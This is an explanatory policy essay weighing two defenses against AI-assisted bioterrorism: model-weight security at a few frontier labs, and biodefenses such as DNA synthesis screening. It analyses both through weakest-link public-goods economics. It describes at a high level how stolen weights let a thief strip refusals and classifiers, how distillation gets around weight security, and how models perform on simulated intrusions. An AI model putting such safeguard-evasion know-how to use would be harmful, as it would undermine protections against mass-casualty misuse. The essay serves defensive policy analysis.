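# Biodefenses that must reach every country versus security at a few AI laboratories

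## What are the two strategies, and what is the argument from reach?

In an AI-assisted biological attack, someone uses an AI system to help make or spread a disease agent. The main concern is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can explain laboratory methods and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Proposals for preventing such attacks, or for limiting the damage, mostly follow one of two strategies. One is to keep the most capable models under the control of the companies that built them, so that the companies' restrictions on dangerous use stay in force. The other is to make disease agents harder to obtain, quicker to notice and less harmful once they spread, on the assumption that dangerous AI capabilities will spread beyond the companies' control sooner or later.

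Few people want only one of the two strategies, but money, specialists and political attention are scarce, and the argument from reach bears on which strategy should get more of them next. A handful of AI companies hold the relevant models, while defenses against disease have to reach a great many firms, governments and people, and an attacker can look for any that the defenses have missed.

### Model weights and what a thief gets with them

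A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers, and anyone with a copy of the finished file and enough computing hardware can run the model. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, usually keeps the file on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Weight theft is copying unpublished weights without the developer's consent, whether by an outsider, such as a hacker or a foreign intelligence service, or by an insider who leaks them. Weight security is the set of measures against such theft.

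Theft matters because a thief can run a model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and run separate programs on their servers to check what goes into the model and what comes out. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei describes one such program at Anthropic, the company he heads. It is a classifier that detects and blocks output about bioweapons, and it accounts for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models. A thief has no reason to run the classifier. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are stolen too, but further training can remove them. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, someone who obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and pass an unrestricted version on to others.

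The developer cannot undo any of this. When a user finds a way to talk a hosted model past its refusals, the developer can fix the weakness or close the account, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's machine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call weights that have become public "irreversibly proliferated", a phrase they also use for a published bioweapon recipe. They suspect that a quiet theft by a rival superpower is less dangerous than public release, because terrorists are far more likely to make bioweapons and would not get the model that way.

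### Why a capable model might help an attacker

Killing on a large scale with a disease takes ability and motive, and few people have both. Amodei observes that a person with the ability has probably spent years on an advanced degree and has a career to lose. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says similarly in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the biological skills. The Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and a budget in the millions of dollars, but its attempts with botulinum and anthrax in the 1990s still failed. Amodei fears that a model could supply the missing skill by walking an ordinary person through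 the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a broken computer.

How close models are to this is in dispute. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, CSIS reports, and developers testing models that year could not rule out such help, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in an experiment on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but that effects in the laboratory were weaker. The computer-based study had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

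*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet; the rest had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and in that one respect resembled what a thief would have. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Pooling all five tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical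 task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a mild hindrance to somewhat more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The tasks were harder than the researchers had expected, which left the trial too small. They had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish; at the rate they saw, they had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The result may also overstate an attacker's chances, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Amodei, drawing on Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, estimates the gain at perhaps two or three times. Only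 the lower of those figures falls within the trial's interval, though the two sources measured different things. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices modestly with laboratory work, and how much more the later ones help is unknown.

### Screening, surveillance and countermeasures

A biodefense is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a biological attack or outbreak, whatever tools the attacker used. The value of weight security against disease, by contrast, depends on how much AI models help attackers. If models hardly help, securing their weights prevents few attacks, while a defense against the pathogen remains useful, often against natural outbreaks too. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, sorts defenses by stage: prevention, detection, attribution (finding out where a pathogen came from), readiness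 and response, and long-term resilience. Most of the defenses in dispute belong to three groups.

Synthesis screening comes earliest, before the attacker has a pathogen. Providers are companies that make DNA or RNA to a customer's specification or sell machines that do. A provider that screens checks what sequence the customer wants and who the customer is before making or shipping anything, and can then refuse the order and report it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, writes in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that almost every way of engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen requires synthetic DNA at some point. The material for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and costs less than $1,000 today, so price is now little obstacle. IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety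 cabinets, and found none as promising.

Surveillance becomes useful once a pathogen is circulating. Laboratories test wastewater, sequence the genomes of the microbes they find and share the results so that someone notices an unusual disease early. This gives responders extra days or weeks, but it prevents no infections by itself and helps little if they lack the means to respond.

Countermeasures are vaccines, drugs, respirators, air-cleaning systems and other means of reducing infection or its harm. Some can be used sooner than others. Stockpiled respirators and equipment that disinfects air with ultraviolet light can protect people from an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Scientists must identify a new pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it, and the vaccine must then be made and delivered. IFP expects countermeasures to take years to develop and deploy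 even if AI speeds up the research, and it values screening largely because screening provides time for that work.

### The argument, premise by premise

No single writer seems to have made the whole argument from reach, so this section combines parts from several. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for guarding model weights. Amodei contrasts pathogens, which spread on their own, with detection, vaccination and treatment, which have to be "organized across large numbers of people". He concludes that prevention must be the main line of defense for now, though he chiefly means the guardrails on models, which weight security helps to keep in force. IFP rejects that conclusion but supplies some of the argument's evidence, from tests in which a determined actor could get hazardous sequences by ordering from providers that screened badly or not at all.

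1. A few frontier developers hold the weights of the models that would help an attacker most. This is an empirical claim, and it may not stay true. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), points out that the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it, so the number of holders tends to grow.
2. Each biodefense needs many parties to adopt it: providers for screening, health authorities for surveillance, and governments and much of the public for countermeasures. This too is empirical, and the number of parties differs widely between the families.
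3. A determined actor finds a party that has not adopted the defense and uses that gap. Whether attackers search, and whether they find what they are looking for, is empirical. Whether one gap is enough to defeat everyone else's efforts depends on how those efforts combine. Where the least protected participant sets the level for all, economists speak of a weakest-link good.
4. So a unit of effort, whether money, staff or political attention, buys more protection at the laboratories. This is the conclusion, and it depends on how efforts combine at the laboratories as well as among the biodefenses.

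The argument depends heavily on the determined actor, an attacker who searches for gaps and tries again after a failure. But a model would help unskilled people most, and Amodei grants that most violent individuals may lack the patience for a project of several months, even with an AI guiding them. Someone like that might also give up when a provider turns down the first DNA order. The argument therefore requires an attacker who is unskilled enough to need the model and persistent enough to try other providers. Amodei answers that ideologically motivated terrorists do put in the time, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that a single case could be enough. That is a fair answer, but it narrows the group that the argument is about.

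Having fewer parties to secure also does not guarantee more protection per unit of effort. A single theft from any developer could release a dangerous model, so the laboratories, though fewer, are still only as secure as the weakest of them. Securing even a few can be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues call security that would keep out a superpower "implausible" and aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who would leak weights out of conviction. If securing one laboratory takes as much effort as bringing a hundred providers into line, the number of parties does not show which strategy gives more protection for the effort.

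### The reply from partial adoption

Defenders of biodefense can accept that adoption will be incomplete. What they deny is that an incomplete defense is close to worthless.

1. A biodefense lowers risk or harm where it is in place, even if others go without. A provider that screens can stop an order and alert the police, and a person in a good respirator breathes in less of the pathogen whatever the neighbors are wearing. This is an empirical claim about effectiveness, that is, how often a defense works where people have adopted it.
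2. An attacker often cannot tell where the gaps are, and a wrong guess may start an investigation. This is empirical, and it concerns screening above all. IFP's name for it is strategic ambiguity.
3. So partial adoption already reduces the number of attacks or the size of an outbreak. This depends on how individual efforts combine: the benefits have to add up, at least roughly, instead of vanishing at the first gap.
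4. Effort spent on biodefense therefore buys protection well before adoption is universal.

Even if every step of the reply holds, it shows only that securing the laboratories is not the better strategy by default, not that biodefense is better. IFP, which has made the reply most fully for screening, rejects what it calls the "weakest-link intuition". But it also finds that patchy screening "buys us almost nothing", because a determined actor has a good chance of getting around a few careful providers. Its case for partial adoption therefore requires most providers to screen.

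A separate argument for biodefense is that the capability will spread whatever the laboratories do. This argument doesn't depend on any view about partial adoption. An essay in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, uses it to argue for resilience over containment. Toner would use limited delays in the spread of models to gain time to build defenses.

The argument from reach is strongest against screening. A gap in screening lets an attacker get the DNA, and the resulting pathogen can infect people even in countries where every provider screens. The argument is easiest to answer for respirators and other protection that works for whoever has it. A shortage of respirators mainly exposes the people without them, although they may infect others.

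## When does the weakest participant set everyone's protection?

Economists treat shared protection as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. They usually assume that contributions add up, so a little more from anyone gives everyone a little more protection. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that contributions can combine in other ways, using the example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island that floods easily. In the version told in the blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012), four people live there, and each decides how high a dike to build along his own stretch of coast. If three build high dikes and the fourth builds a low one, the sea comes in over the low dike and floods the whole island.

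Suppose three of the dikes are 3 meters high and the fourth is 1 meter high. The value of adding another meter depends on the rule for combining the heights. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the individual efforts (here, heights) and G is the protection everyone gets. The rules use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Formula | Dikes of 3, 3, 3 and 1 | Low dike raised to 2 | One high dike raised to 4 |
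|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | G = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker-link (one version) | G = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 2 | 2.67 | 2.09 |
| Summation | G = x₁ + … + xₙ | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Best-shot | G = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a 2004 chapter prompted by computer security, uses a city wall to explain the three pure rules. If the wall's strength depends on all the work put into it, everyone's efforts add up. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection is best-shot, meaning that it depends on the largest single effort. Designing a vaccine is close to best-shot, since one laboratory's success can serve the whole world, although somebody still has to manufacture and deliver the doses.

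Richard Cornes added the intermediate weaker-link case in 1993. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses it for countries that try to keep foreign plants and animals out: effort above the lowest level still helps, but by less and less. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, put the whole family into one formula:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

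The weights β set how much each participant counts, and ρ sets how easily one participant's effort can replace another's. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum effort. In the table's weaker-link row, where ρ is −1 and the weights are equal, an extra meter on the low dike adds more than seven times as much as an extra meter on a high one.

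There are many possible rules between "the weakest participant decides everything" and "everyone counts equally". The argument from reach depends on something close to the first, the minimum rule. Under a weaker-link rule, it still makes sense to spend most on the laggards, but the others' efforts also help.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks found a problem with the island example, because a resident can build a dike around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbor. In Brooks's version, two people share a square island, and each has a coastline as long as two of the island's sides. A resident who walls himself in has to build a dike as long as three sides instead of two, which costs more, but his neighbor's low dike can no longer flood him. A country can protect itself in much the same way by stockpiling respirators for its own people, but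 it can't do so through screening.

### Why larger groups are harder to protect

Varian also works out how much effort each participant would choose. Participant i gains vᵢ if the defense holds and pays cᵢ per unit of effort. The chance that the defense holds, P(G), rises with G but more and more slowly. A participant who alone determined the outcome would add effort until the next unit was worth no more than it cost. This happens at the effort level x that satisfies vᵢ × P′(x) = cᵢ, where P′(x) is the extra chance of success per unit of effort.

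Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least active of the others. Each participant therefore matches that participant, up to the level it would have chosen for itself. This allows many Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no one gains by changing course alone. Everyone can do nothing, or everyone can make the same effort at any level up to a ceiling set by the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Under summation, the participant with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the rest free-ride.

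In a hypothetical example, suppose the probability of success is P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and everyone values success at 1. Two participants whose effort costs 0.1 per unit will reach at most a 90 percent chance of success. If a third joins whose effort costs 0.5 per unit, the best chance anyone can expect under the weakest-link rule falls to 50 percent, because that is where the newcomer would stop if acting alone. Under summation, it would still be 90 percent.

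The combined gain of all three is largest at about 77 percent, so the first two have a reason to pay part of the third one's costs. But they would need to know those costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when participants know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

A large, mixed group is more likely than a small one to include somebody like the third participant. But if all the participants are identical, Varian finds that adding more doesn't change the outcome under the weakest-link rule.

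Participants in Varian's model fall short only by choice, but real ones also fail by accident, such as when an employee approves the wrong order or an intruder guesses a password. If each of n parties avoids failure with probability q, and failures are independent, then all of them avoid failure with probability q^n. At q = 0.99, that is 95 percent for 5 parties and 13 percent for 200. The group is less reliable than its weakest member because every member adds some risk. For 200 parties to be as reliable as 5, each could fail only about once in 4,000 times instead of once in 100.

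This calculation is the best support for the idea that a handful of parties is easier to secure than hundreds, but the result depends on q as well as n. Five parties that each hold with probability 0.9 will all hold 59 percent of the time, while 200 parties at 0.999 will all hold 82 percent of the time. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that the laboratories are easier to secure has to show that a laboratory is about as likely to keep out its attackers as a provider is to catch a dangerous order.

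Failures are also seldom independent. Providers may run the same screening software and share its blind spots, and AI companies may rely on the same cloud services. If the 200 parties each still fail 1 percent of the time, but always together, then all of them hold 99 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. If half of each party's risk comes from a common cause and half from its own accidents, the figure is about 36 percent. Failures that coincide are therefore better for a weakest-link good than failures that are spread out, because the first failure does all the damage.

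A best-shot good, by contrast, needs only one success. If five backup systems each work half the time and fail independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one works. If they always fail together, the chance is only 50 percent.

Even when the figures are right, q^n is only the chance that no gap exists. The chance of a successful attack also depends on whether anyone searches for a gap, and an attacker who does will start with the parties that look weakest.

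### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

People may also hold back because they doubt that everyone else will do their part. Hirshleifer thought they would naturally settle on the best stable outcome, since everyone prefers it. According to Cornes and Hartley, experiments have not supported his prediction.

The best-known of these experiments is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played the same game for up to ten rounds, without talking to one another. In each round every student privately chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, and then learned the lowest number in the group. The payment in dollars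 was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

The students' first choices were widely scattered, and within ten rounds 72 percent had moved to the lowest effort, even though nobody could gain by cheating and the best outcome was obvious. The researchers then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never leave a student worse off. Immediately, 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the researchers brought the cost back, 84 percent of the students were at the lowest effort within five rounds, despite having just seen nearly everyone cooperate.

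Some of the same students later played in pairs, where high effort was much easier to sustain. Crawford observes that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in a small group and a poor one in a large group. The payments explain why. Suppose a student considers only 7 and 1, and expects the others to do the same. Choosing 7 pays better on average only if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is at least one half. A student with one partner therefore needs to be only about 50 percent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a student with fifteen others needs to be more than 95 percent sure of each of them. This is the same q^n calculation as before, with q now standing for the student's confidence in each of the others.

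Pairs who stayed together had a further advantage, because a player could accept a poor payment for a round or two in the hope of getting the partner to choose higher. Crawford thinks only the fixed pairs tried to influence each other in this way.

The order of moves matters too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play one after another and found strong support for the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule. They saw only partial progress when everyone had to choose at the same time. Moving in sequence also helps in Varian's theory, where only the best of the stable outcomes remains if each participant can see what the previous one did.

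A 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber qualifies the finding about size more directly. His groups started small and grew slowly, and newcomers could see how the group had played so far. Some sustained a level of effort that groups starting at full size could not reach. Large groups can apparently cooperate if they grow from a small group that already does.

That is encouraging for joint efforts by governments and companies, which can talk, publish standards and watch one another. The Texas students could do none of these. The experiments are evidence that doubt about others can make a large group fail even when everyone has the same interests. They are much weaker evidence about how a few hundred companies in different countries would behave with real money and legal obligations at stake.

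### Smallpox as a true case

Disease eradication is the standard real example of a weakest-link good, and the economist Scott Barrett has analyzed it as one. Smallpox had to stop spreading in every country. As long as it circulated in even one, travelers could bring it back to countries that had eliminated it, so those countries had to keep paying for vaccination or checks on arrivals. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries could then stop routine vaccination for good.

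Eradication was a weakest-link problem only for that final benefit, which arrived when the last country stopped the disease. Vaccination protected the vaccinated whatever happened in Somalia, and each country that stopped the disease saved its own people from it, so those benefits added up country by country.

Countries also had unusually good incentives to eradicate smallpox, and nobody was working to keep the virus in circulation. A country that did too little suffered from smallpox itself, and richer countries had reason to help pay for the final stage because eradication would save them money permanently.

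### Participants who do not share the harm

Everyone on Anarchia lives behind the same dikes. A resident whose dike is too low loses his own house, so he has a strong reason to match his neighbors once he trusts them to build. A company that sells DNA without screening it has less reason to change, because if one of its orders leads to an outbreak, nearly all the harm falls on other people, many of them in other countries.

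Skipping the checks may also be good for business. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that providers with little or no screening can charge less, deliver faster and ask for less paperwork, and so may attract customers whose orders other providers would question. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on others rather than on whoever causes it, an externality.

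In Varian's terms, such a provider has a very small v and an ordinary c. It would choose almost no effort even if it were certain that all the others would screen, and under the weakest-link rule that limits everyone's protection to almost nothing. The group then has no better outcome to coordinate on. Talking, building trust and letting someone else go first help people who want the same thing, but they do little to move a company that would rather not screen, so somebody has to change what that company gains or loses.

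One way is to make the effort free. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, an automated screening service that providers can use for free. When effort cost the Texas students nothing, almost all of them made it, and they stopped when the cost returned, which suggests that a subsidy would have to be permanent. But the comparison overstates how well a subsidy would work, because the students had something to gain from a high group minimum. A provider that doesn't care about the outcome has no reason to use even a free tool, and it may lose the sales that the tool would block.

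Liability can also encourage effort if it follows a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the others' losses. Everyone also knows from the standard how much effort to expect from the rest. Varian shows that making someone pay for any failure, however careful he was, does not in general work for a weakest-link good, because everyone's effort is necessary and a participant who expects full compensation has no reason to make any. Even under a negligence rule, a small DNA company could never pay for a pandemic, and a court can enforce its standard only where it has jurisdiction.

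An AI company loses something very valuable if its model weights leak, so it has a selfish reason to guard them, which a careless DNA provider lacks. But the company's loss may be far smaller than the harm a thief could do with the model.

### A test for weakest-link defenses

A missing participant defeats a defense completely only if an attacker can find the gap, reach it, and gain everything by using it.

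The sea runs in wherever the dike is lowest, but an attacker has to find the gap. Suppose that one of 100 participants has a gap, and an attacker gets a single try without knowing which one it is. The attacker's chance of success is 1 percent, and each participant who closes a gap lowers it, which is close to summation. If the attacker knows where the gap is, or can keep trying at no risk, the chance rises toward 100 percent and the minimum rule applies. Baum and colleagues assume the second situation when they describe a "weakest link attack", in which someone gets around screening by finding a provider with inadequate security. How easily attackers can find such a provider for DNA orders is an empirical question.

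An attacker needs time and money to reach the gap and runs some risk of arrest. The provider there may also sell only to known institutions, or only within its own country. In Varian's simple model of one defender and one attacker, each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter the attack. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker still keeps trying. A gap that is hard to reach may therefore stop most attackers, but not one who values success above almost everything else. The argument that biodefenses must reach every country depends on attackers this determined.

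How much an attacker gains from a gap depends on what lies behind it. A breach in a dike floods the whole island, but a thief who steals from the least secure AI developer gets only that developer's model, which may be less capable than the others. Zakaria and colleagues describe screening as one of several imperfect layers, including customer checks, export licenses and disease surveillance, so an attacker who gets past one may still face another. They add that he can choose a country where several layers are weak. Many countries neither require screening by law nor have the means to do it, and if an attacker can buy there, one gap may help him nearly as much as the minimum rule implies.

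## How many parties must act to keep dangerous weights secure?

Security at an AI company protects against bioterrorism only if the company holds a model that would help a bioterrorist. The number of parties that must act therefore depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Nobody has established that level, but one can count the developers whose models exceed various levels of general ability and see whether there are still only a few.

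### Developers at and near the frontier

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, with a score of 162.5. The table counts the developers whose best model in those data scored at or above each of five cutoffs. It also shows how many months each cutoff is behind Claude Fable 5, based on the 14-point trend. London-based Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it.

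| Cutoff | Months behind the leader | Developers | American | Chinese | French | Added at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 155 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| 150 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Thinking Machines, Z.ai |
| 145 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 | MiniMax |
| 140 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 | Nvidia, Mistral |

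Two developers are certainly a handful, and eight arguably are. Both counts are approximate, because most scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, and Meta and DeepSeek exceed the 155 cutoff by only 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, lists newer models released since September, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November. New releases can only raise the count at a fixed cutoff.

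The index can miss models that matter for biology. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model can score low and still be very capable in its field, so a model built only to design proteins or genomes might not appear near the top. The index also leaves out models that a developer has trained but not released, which a thief would want too. Among released models, OpenAI alone has nine listed at 155 or above, though some of them probably share the same weights.

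A developer's nationality affects who can make it act. The American government could set security rules for both developers above 160, but at 155 it would need China's cooperation. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In the opinion essay *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith says that many developers abroad have not committed to the biosecurity standards of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, though he does not compare the companies one by one. He wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on common norms.

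Whether a company publishes its weights matters more here than its nationality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta keep the weights of their leading models private, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs. Alibaba publishes some and keeps others, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. Anyone can download published weights, so no one needs to steal them. The best open-weight model in the September data, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored higher. Google's best model scored almost the same, at 157.1.

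About two or three developers had to be secured to keep abilities beyond those of Kimi K3 from an attacker, even fewer than in the argument from reach. No level of security at the American companies would have kept an attacker from getting the abilities that Kimi K3 already has.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report on weight theft that most later work builds on. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by which attackers each should be able to stop.

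| Level | Attackers that the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The upper levels require a company to change how it works, not just buy better software. It has to keep its weights on a small number of closely controlled machines and let very few people access them. Suppose 200 employees can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The company's yearly risk of an insider leak is then about 2 percent. If it cuts the number of employees with access to 20, the risk falls to about 0.2 percent.

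At SL5, defenders would also isolate the machines and restrict how much data can leave them. A model's answers are short pieces of text, while its weights are an enormous file, so a slow connection can carry the answers but would greatly delay copying the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only connection out carries one megabit per second, copying them would take about three months, which leaves defenders time to notice the theft.

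*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from 2026 to turn the top security level into requirements for data centers, describes attackers with a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The standard also has to let developers work productively and update their systems, which is one reason they can't just keep the weights locked away. Researchers need the weights to test and improve a model, and the servers that answer customers' requests use them all day.

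Outsiders know little about the security levels companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker notes that developers do not publish this information and that some weights are still stored on researchers' machines, including laptops. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said it had designed them against attackers such as organized criminals and terrorist groups, but not against the most capable states. That would put its aim near SL3, though this is the company's own account and does not show that it reached that level.

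Independent specialists treat SL5 as not yet achieved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, which would make little sense if any developer had already done so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not think companies can keep out a superpower.

SL3 might be enough against bioterrorists, because a terrorist group's ability to break into computers is much closer to a criminal gang's than to an intelligence agency's. But the levels are defined by types of attacker, and attackers are improving. Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded groups more dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Several models can now complete a good part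 of it unaided. The simulation has no defenders, so it exaggerates what the models could do to a real company. Even so, a developer that could keep out criminals in 2024 may need stronger protection to keep out the same criminals now.

### Cloud companies, chip makers and governments

A developer rarely has sole control over every machine that runs its model. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which run the data centers. Running a model in a data center requires loading its weights onto the machines there, so the data center's owner shares responsibility for securing them. The owner's staff can reach the hardware, and so can the contractors who install and repair it.

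Keeping weights secure also depends on chip and equipment suppliers. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a processor has to work with them unencrypted. A flaw in the processor, or in the low-level software that comes with it, could expose them at that point. An intelligence agency might also tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center.

Governments can hold model weights too. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists work on American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos is presumably better guarded than most companies, but each additional copy must also be protected.

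These parties add less to the count than they otherwise would because developers share them. A few large cloud companies and one dominant chip designer, Nvidia, serve much of the American industry. If the five American developers at the 155 cutoff each had three outside partners of their own, there would be 20 organizations to secure, compared with eight if all five used the same three.

The methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems are also worth protecting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds 44 ways to obtain these insights. A rival can pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND observes that weights can be kept in one place, while insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain. A leaked insight does not give a terrorist a working model, but it can help another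 developer produce one, and that developer may publish the weights.

Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, which it can get by paying for access. Even good weight security does not prevent this. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic added safeguards against distillation to Claude Fable 5.

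### One theft is enough

A thief needs only one dangerous model, so when several developers have comparable models, weight security depends on the least secure developer. This makes it a weakest-link good, as biodefense is according to the argument from reach.

By the q^n formula from the previous section, the chance of a theft rises with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in any year, and the thefts are independent. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With 15, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. To bring the risk for 15 developers back to 41 percent, each would have to cut its own risk from 10 percent to about 3.5 percent.

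The 10 percent is an assumption, and no public record of thefts would support an estimate. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing cases. It also shows that even a small group's risk grows over time. Five developers that each face a 10 percent risk every year have a 79 percent chance of at least one theft over three years, the same as 15 developers in one year.

Real developers differ in how secure they are, and those differences matter more than the number of developers. In another hypothetical group of five, four developers each have a 2 percent yearly risk of theft and the fifth has a 30 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 35 percent. If the four became perfectly secure, that chance would fall only to 30 percent. If the fifth matched the other four instead, it would fall to about 10 percent. A government with a limited budget for weight security should therefore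 spend it on the least secure developer with a dangerous model. That may well be a younger company that is a few months behind the leaders and has a much smaller security staff.

The weakest-link rule applies only among models that are dangerous and that the attacker can't get more easily elsewhere. Mistral's best model scores 142.5 on Epoch's index, far below the best open-weight models, so stealing it would give an attacker little that he could not already download. A theft from Anthropic or OpenAI would give him something new. On the September figures, these were the only two developers whose carelessness could spoil everyone else's efforts. If each had the 10 percent yearly risk from the illustration, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 19 percent.

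### A fixed capability spreads

Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any given time, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus. The number of companies at the frontier stays small because training a frontier model costs more each year, even though matching any given ability gets cheaper.

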